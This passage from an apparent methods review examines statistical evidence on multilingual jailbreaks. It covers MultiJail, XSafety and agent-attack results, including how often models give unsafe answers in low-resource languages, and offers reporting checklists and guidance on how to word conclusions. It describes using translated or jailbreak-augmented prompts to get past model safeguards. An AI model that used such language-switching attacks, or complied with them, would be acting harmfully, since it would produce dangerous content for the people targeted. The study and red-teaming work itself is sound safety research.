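Zhang and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to a much larger data set. They sent MultiJail's 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, which gave about 1.9 million responses. Their item response model comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. For prompt i, configuration j and language L,

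log odds of a safe response = α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]

Here θ_j is the configuration's overall safety, β_i is how hard the prompt is to refuse, and γ_L is how much the language adds to that difficulty for every configuration. The interaction terms δ_jL and τ_iL are how far the configuration and the prompt each depart from that shared language effect. The multiplier α_i is how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones. In English, γ, δ and τ are all zero.

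The model has 2,835 values of τ, one for each prompt in each language other than English. A horseshoe prior, which is a shrinkage method, pulls most of them close to zero but leaves the largest mostly unchanged. The model also requires some prompts that work the same way in every language, because otherwise a harder language would be indistinguishable from a set of harder prompts. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical method to choose 40 of these prompts, called anchors. In simulations with a realistic mix of gaps affecting half the prompts, 27% of the chosen anchors were wrong, compared with 50% for a random choice. When the gaps still affected half the prompts but all went in the same direction, 60% were wrong. The division between language-wide and prompt-specific effects is therefore less certain than the overall safety scores.

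English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Grok's bypass rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Poor comprehension doesn't explain the lower rates in those three low-resource languages, because Grok failed to understand only about 2% of the prompts in them, and removing those cases changed each rate by less than a percentage point. GPT models often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese, as expected.

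The 61 configurations come from 16 base models, most of them run at four randomness settings, so they are not independent. The overall safety scores of configurations of the same model differed by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.465 for configurations of different models with similar bypass rates. English was least safe for 6 of the 16 base models (37.5%), close to the 36.1% found by counting configurations, but the Wilson interval widens from 25–49% to 18–61%. Even the wider interval is too narrow, because four of the six are Grok models from one developer. Pooled averages also give more weight to models with more configurations. English had the highest bypass rate in the pooled data, where more than a quarter of the configurations were of Grok models.

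The reversal recurred on a second prompt set, XSafety, but partly in different models. English was least safe for 22 of the 53 configurations tested on it. Compared with the first prompt set, these included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the largest prompt-specific gaps cluster in physical crimes, especially theft. Among the 100 largest values of τ, the 18 for theft averaged 4.0, compared with 2.2 for discrimination. However, at least eight of those 18 are for the same request, about hot-wiring a car, in different languages. Without those eight, the theft average falls to 2.1. Most of the apparent effect of theft therefore comes from one prompt, whose Bengali version was mistranslated.

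### Agents and the time to a first jailbreak

*Helpful to a Fault* tested models that act as agents, using tools to carry out tasks over several turns. An automated attacker tried up to ten strategies on each of 176 prompts, and the study recorded which strategy first succeeded. It analysed the results using survival analysis, in which the hazard is the chance that the next strategy succeeds if all earlier ones have failed. A hazard ratio is the hazard in one language divided by the hazard in English.

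| Language compared with English | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.73 to 1.38 | 0.84 to 1.29 |
| French | 0.95 to 1.44 | 0.84 to 1.53 | 1.04 to 1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73 to 1.16 | 0.83 to 1.65 | 1.11 to 1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 1.95 | 0.94 to 1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80 to 1.35 | 0.79 to 1.47 | 1.18 to 2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44 to 0.74 | 0.87 to 1.69 | 0.72 to 1.37 |

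Five of these eighteen 95% intervals exclude a hazard ratio of 1, and chance alone would produce about one such interval. When the intervals are converted to p-values, two gaps remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. These are Telugu for Qwen3-Next, with a hazard ratio of about 0.57, and Urdu for Gemini 3 Flash, with about 1.57. Telugu and Urdu are the two lowest-resource languages in the study, and they differ from English in opposite directions.

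The Telugu result is less convincing evidence of better safeguards. The study also scored how much of each harmful task the agent completed, and Qwen3-Next scored slightly higher in Telugu (74.1%) than in English (72.6%). In the conversations, the model often attempted the task but used its tools incorrectly, so the attack did not count as a success. Under one of Sun and colleagues' criteria, a real difference in safeguards should appear in both measures. For Gemini, both were higher in Urdu than in English.

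The 176 prompts are four versions of each of 44 harmful tasks. The analysis allows for some tasks being easier than others, but if one version of a task is unusually easy in Urdu, the other three may be too. The intervals would then be too narrow.

*Helpful to a Fault* concludes that attack success does not consistently increase in lower-resource languages. The intervals support this, but they don't show that language is irrelevant. GPT-5.1 has no significant gap, but its hazard could be almost twice as high in Hindi as in English. English also had the lowest share of successful attacks of all seven languages for both GPT-5.1 (44.3%) and Gemini (59.7%). This is compatible with attacks being modestly less successful in English, for reasons that have little to do with how much text the other languages have.

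### Weighing the results against the expected gap

Several studies find more failures in low-resource languages, or in languages other than English generally. They include the tests of GPT-4 in Zulu, of Olmo 3.1 in 60 languages and of the ten models that Nawal and colleagues compared. Making many comparisons in noisy data does not explain gaps that large in that many models.

The opposite result, a higher bypass rate in English, has stronger evidence for Grok than for Sonnet. Grok's higher rate was measured across more than 200,000 responses to 315 prompts in four languages, and it remained after a check for comprehension. For Sonnet, the difference comes from a few failures that did not recur with a second prompt set.

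Different prompts and judges could explain some of the disagreement between studies, but results also differ between models within one study. On the same HarmBench requests, with the same judge, Llama 3.1 70B's failure rate was 29 percentage points higher in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, while the interval for Sonnet 4 excludes a gap above about 3 points. This contrast meets most of the criteria for a credible interaction, since it is large on the percentage-point scale, comes from within one study and recurs on AdvBench. There, Llama's average was 25 points in the three low-resource languages and 3 in the high-resource ones, while Sonnet's was below 1 in both.

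The average language gap therefore depends heavily on which models a study includes. A set of small open models will show a large gap, and a set with many versions of Grok may show a reversed gap. Neither average predicts the gap in a new model, so researchers have to measure it with enough prompts in each language of interest.

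## What to report and how to judge a published claim

Readers can check a claimed language gap only if the study includes enough information to recalculate it. Researchers already have most of that information when they finish a test, so reporting it takes almost no extra work. Only checking the translations and the judge takes much more.

### A reporting list

| What to report | Why readers need it |
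|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider, test dates and settings | Developers update models under the same name, and settings can change the bypass rate |
| Failures and prompts in each language, as counts | A percentage hides how few failures a ratio depends on |
| Unclear and missing responses, and whether they stay in the denominator | This choice can reverse the order of two languages |
| Attempts per prompt, and the rule for combining them | Extra attempts raise the rate even if the safeguards are equally strong |
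| Prompts that failed in both languages, in only one, and in neither | The totals alone don't show how precise a matched comparison is |
| The interval method, and what it treats as independent | Repeated or related responses can make an interval too narrow |
| The judge's correct and incorrect verdicts in each language, as counts | A higher false-positive rate in one language can create a gap |
| Who translated and checked the prompts, and what happened to bad translations | A few softened requests can look like failures |
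| Every language, model and attack tested | The reported gap may be the largest of many |
| Which comparisons the researcher planned in advance | A gap picked out afterwards is weaker evidence |

Counts also help readers find mistakes. The text of the MultiJail paper reports an English failure rate of 57.17% for the open model Vicuna, but no whole number of failures out of 315 produces that figure. The paper's table gives 57.14%, which matches 180 failures.

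### Sharing results without the harmful text

A results file needs one row per response, with the prompt number, language, attempt number, harm type, translation rating, and the verdicts of the judge and any human reader. It doesn't need the text of the prompt or response. For one test of MultiJail in ten languages, the file would have 3,150 rows, and anyone could use it to count the discordant prompts or repeat the analysis without the bad translations.

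Even a file without text can help an attacker if its prompt numbers match a public list, because the attacker can look up which request to send in which language. The researcher can use random numbers instead, keeping the same number for a request in every language, and release the key once the developer has fixed the problem. The researcher should also merge very small harm categories, because a category with only one prompt identifies that prompt. If the file is still too sensitive, the researcher can publish just the four matched counts for each pair of languages, which are enough for McNemar's test.

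The Frontier Model Forum recommends standard rules for disclosing methods and aggregate results while keeping sensitive test items private. It also warns that translators, machine translation services and annotation platforms give those items more ways to leak. Zhang and colleagues, who used prompts that were already public, released their data and code.

### Medical checklists and official guidance

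Medical researchers have used similar checklists for decades, including CONSORT for randomised trials and STROBE for observational studies. Both cover the number of participants at each stage and the precision of the main estimates. CONSORT also covers which analyses were planned and which were exploratory, and includes a recommendation to give both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes. STROBE covers how researchers chose the study size and handled missing data.

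A language comparison resembles a drug trial in that the researcher chooses the language of each request. But translation can change the request, so a language study has to report translation checks that a drug trial doesn't need. Completing a checklist doesn't make a study sound, since a researcher can fully describe an unreliable judge.

Official guidance on AI evaluation addresses many of the same points. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, includes a section on analysis and reporting. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026, NIST asks evaluators to state whether a score describes only the questions in the test or a wider population of similar questions. NIST also wants evaluators to disclose the assumptions behind their statistical models.

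The most detailed advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It asks evaluators to do the following:

- report standard errors or intervals, and use a power analysis to choose the number of items where possible
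- check automated judges against human labels on a representative sample
- record the model version, provider and settings, and keep full logs of the responses and the judging
- use separate items for adjusting prompts and for the final results.

It also describes preregistration (writing down and approving the experiments before testing the model) as best practice. However, its scope excludes refusal testing and other tests of safeguards, so it doesn't directly cover jailbreak comparisons. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is more directly relevant. It recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script, harm category, attack method and disagreement between raters. It also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product, because a failure outside English could come from the model or from a filter added around it.

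### The institutes' own ten-language test

The same network had already run the ten-language test that Vij and colleagues describe. The test covered two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with up to 699 prompts per language. Native speakers checked the translations. The safety results used human labels wherever they differed from the judge's, so the judge's frequent errors in Japanese didn't bias the Japanese safety rate.

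Their report is less useful for measuring a gap in bypass rates. They call the models A and B without saying which is which. Their main measure is the share of "acceptable" responses, which must be relevant as well as safe, so the share of unacceptable responses isn't a bypass rate. The results come from one run per language, although repeat runs in English and Japanese were consistent.

Acceptable responses averaged 85.1% for model A and 73.7% for model B, and Vij and colleagues conclude that safeguards lag slightly outside English. At a rate of 85%, with 699 separate prompts in each language, the difference between two languages has a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Matching the prompts across languages would probably narrow that margin.

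They also report a surprising result for privacy, where English scored about 8 points below the best other language for model A and 14 points below for model B. With 148 privacy prompts and a rate of 85%, the margin of error on the difference between two languages is about 8 points, before accounting for the fact that the other language was picked because it scored best. Chance could therefore explain the result for model A, but it is a less likely explanation for model B.

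### What system cards tell readers

System cards describe developers' safety tests of new models, and their summaries often give results in words. Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models", and reports high harmless response rates on such requests for Claude Opus 5. These statements give no rate for any language, so they can't support a claim about a language gap. To judge such a claim, readers need the number of failures, the number of prompts and the interval for each language from the card's detailed results. An average over languages isn't enough, because many safe responses in Spanish could hide failures in Yoruba.

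Readers should also note which version of a system card they used. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised it six days later. One change clarified that observing no failures in the alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The same caution applies when a model never failed in a particular language during testing.

### Recovering the counts behind "three times as likely"

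The evidence for this claim about low-resource languages comes from Deng and colleagues, who ran the MultiJail prompts on the June 2023 releases of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo (which they call ChatGPT). Each model answered each prompt once per language, with randomness set to its minimum. The paper reports failures as percentages of 315 prompts, which convert to whole numbers.

| Language | Resource class | ChatGPT failures | GPT-4 failures |
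|---|---|---|---|
| English | reference | 2 | 3 |
| Chinese | high | 7 | 11 |
| Italian | high | 9 | 8 |
| Vietnamese | high | 25 | 15 |
| Arabic | medium | 19 | 11 |
| Korean | medium | 31 | 12 |
| Thai | medium | 57 | 16 |
| Bengali | low | 89 | 40 |
| Swahili | low | 25 | 20 |
| Javanese | low | 27 | 36 |

The high-resource group in the claim consists of Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and excludes English. Each group has 945 responses. ChatGPT failed 141 times in the low-resource languages and 41 times in the high-resource ones, and GPT-4 failed 96 and 34 times, respectively.

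Those responses aren't independent, because every language uses the same 315 requests. The paper doesn't give matched outcomes for each pair of languages, but it gives the share of requests that failed in at least one language of each class, which limits how much the failures could have clustered on the same requests. ChatGPT's 41 high-resource failures came from 34 requests, and its 141 low-resource failures came from 111. GPT-4's 34 high-resource failures came from 18 requests, and its 96 low-resource failures came from 72.

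| Low-resource compared with high-resource | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate ratio | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Interval if all responses are independent | 2.5 to 4.8 | 1.9 to 4.1 |
| Interval with the most clustering the counts allow | 2.2 to 5.3 | 1.6 to 5.1 |
| Difference (points) | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Interval if all responses are independent | 8.0 to 13.2 | 4.3 to 8.9 |
| Interval from one rate per language | −8.6 to 29.8 | 0.9 to 12.2 |

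The third row also assumes that no request failed in both groups, which makes the interval as wide as possible. Both ratios are still clearly above 1. The last row treats the six languages as samples from their resource classes. ChatGPT's interval is very wide there because Bengali had 89 failures, while Swahili had 25, the same as Vietnamese.

### Checking the other items on the list

Unclear responses don't explain the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages. Deng and colleagues kept these responses in the denominator when calculating bypass rates. For ChatGPT, 63 of the 945 low-resource responses were unclear, compared with 5 of the high-resource ones. Leaving out unclear responses raises the ratio of the low-resource bypass rate to the high-resource rate from 3.4 to 3.7 for ChatGPT and from 2.8 to 3.0 for GPT-4.

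Randomness in the responses doesn't explain it either. The researchers tested ChatGPT three more times with more random word choice and found average rates of 16.5% in the low-resource languages and 5.3% in the high-resource ones, a ratio of 3.1. The reported standard deviations measure variation between runs on the same prompts, so they can't replace a confidence interval for similar requests.

The judge is a weaker point. GPT-4 scored every response, including its own, after Google Translate had converted it to English. In a pilot test, its labels agreed closely with human labels (a kappa of 0.86), but the humans also read the translations, so their agreement can't show whether translation made garbled answers look harmful. If the judge made no errors in the high-resource languages and caught every real failure, it would have to wrongly flag 11% of safe responses in low-resource languages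 to explain ChatGPT's gap, and 7% to explain GPT-4's. Error rates that high are possible, but the paper has no measurements for individual languages to confirm or rule them out.

Zhang and colleagues' audit found 40 poor translations. Even if all 40 were in Bengali and each had caused a false failure, ChatGPT's ratio would still be 2.5, though GPT-4's would fall to 1.6. The audit didn't cover Swahili or Javanese. When Deng and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT test with machine-translated prompts, the average failure rate outside English rose only from 10.2% to 11.2%.

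The choice of languages can also affect the measured gap. The pilot tested 15 prompts in 30 languages, and average failure rates rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. The researchers then chose three languages from each class, but the paper gives no rule for the choice. If they favoured languages with striking pilot results, the final gap could be exaggerated. However, the pilot had already suggested the direction of the gap, so the main comparison wasn't simply picked afterwards as the largest of many.

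### Which conclusions survive

The data support the narrow claim well, provided the judge's errors weren't much more common in low-resource languages. On plain MultiJail requests, both models gave unsafe answers more often in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese than in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. "About three times" summarizes the estimates fairly, although the true ratio for either model could be below 2.5 or above 4.

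The figure doesn't measure the gap with English. The low-resource rate was 24 times the English rate for ChatGPT and 11 times for GPT-4, but those ratios depend on only two English failures for ChatGPT and three for GPT-4. Assuming independent responses, the intervals for the ratios run from about 6 to 94 for ChatGPT and from about 3.4 to 33 for GPT-4.

The paper also reports that unsafe content rises as language resources fall, but the evidence for a steady rise is weaker. GPT-4 failed 39 times in the medium-resource languages and 34 times in the high-resource ones, a ratio of 1.15 with an interval of 0.7 to 1.8. ChatGPT failed more than twice as many times in Thai as in Swahili or Javanese, which have fewer resources. Excluding Bengali, ChatGPT's failure rate in the low-resource languages was 1.9 times its rate in the high-resource ones.

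The threefold gap disappeared when the researchers added an English jailbreak prompt to each request. ChatGPT then failed on 79.4% of requests in the low-resource languages and 81.9% in the high-resource ones, and GPT-4 failed on 44.8% and 40.2%. The claim therefore applies to plain requests and isn't a sound basis for predicting how much using a low-resource language adds to a stronger attack.

The higher failure rate in low-resource languages also didn't hold for every model in the paper. The open models Llama 2 and Vicuna failed less often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, but 33% of Llama's low-resource responses and 62% of Vicuna's were unclear. Among clear responses, Llama's failure rates were almost equal (2.5% and 2.4%), and Vicuna's was 75% in low-resource languages and 44% in high-resource ones.

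Zhang and colleagues later tested the same prompts. GPT models often followed the 2023 pattern, but 22 of 61 configurations failed most often in English. The two studies used different judges and numbers of attempts, so their rates aren't directly comparable. The direction of the gap within each model is more informative, and shows that the 2023 pattern isn't a general rule.

A fuller version of the claim would be: "On 315 plain requests, the June 2023 releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave unsafe answers about three times as often in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese."

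### Wording a conclusion

The table gives model sentences for four strengths of evidence. The Yoruba example is invented, and the others use results for ChatGPT and GPT-4o.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | A harmful response confirmed by a fluent reader | "The model gave usable harmful advice on 2 of 50 requests in Yoruba, and a Yoruba speaker confirmed both. The test was too small to show whether this happens more often than in English." |
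| A gap is suggested | A higher observed rate, with an interval that includes equality | "GPT-4o complied with 16 of 200 requests in Bengali and 8 of 200 in English. The difference of 4 points (95% interval −0.8 to 9.0) suggests a higher rate in Bengali, but the rates could be equal." |
| A gap is established | An interval that excludes equality, and a gap too large for plausible judge or translation errors | "ChatGPT complied with 89 of 315 requests in Bengali and 2 in English, a difference of 28 points (95% interval 23 to 33). To explain this, the judge would have to wrongly flag about 28% of safe Bengali responses." |
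| A gap above a stated size is excluded | An interval entirely below a limit chosen in advance | "GPT-4o's bypass rate on AdvBench was 0.6 points higher in Bengali than in English (95% interval −0.4 to 1.8). An increase of more than 2 points is unlikely on similar requests, but the Bengali rate could still be several times the English rate." |

The intervals in these sentences treat the two sets of responses as independent, and a real report should state this assumption. It should also state how many other comparisons the researcher ran, if any. "No significant difference" is a poor substitute for the second or fourth sentence, because it could describe either one.

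### When a warning shouldn't wait

One objection to strict reporting norms is that they could delay warnings about the languages that need them most. A language with few translators may never get a study with 500 prompts and two native-speaking reviewers. If researchers publish only established gaps in bypass rates, its speakers may look safe because nobody has tested their language properly.

The objection is strong against norms that decide which results can be published, but much weaker against norms about how researchers word them. A confirmed failure in a single response is worth reporting to the developer immediately, and researchers can report that a small study suggests a gap. Reporting counts and intervals wouldn't have delayed the 2023 warning about Bengali, because the researchers already had the data.

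A developer can also act before anyone has measured a gap well. Suppose a model complies with 3 of 50 harmful requests in Hausa and none of 50 in English. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.24, so the result doesn't establish a gap, but the Hausa rate could be as high as 16%. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance the gap is real, a precaution is worth taking when its downsides are less than 30% of the harm it would prevent if the gap exists.

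The Frontier Model Forum suggests setting a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages and covering more languages in jailbreak tests than in tests of ordinary use, because an attacker can choose any language. Neither measure requires proof that a particular language is less safe.

Precautions also have downsides, which may fall on speakers of the same language. A stricter filter in Hausa could block harmless medical or legal questions, and a false alarm could take scarce translators away from a language with a larger problem. The developer should therefore prefer precautions that are easy to reverse, such as extra monitoring, and track how often harmless requests in the same language are refused. The developer can then use a larger test to decide whether to keep, strengthen or remove the precaution.
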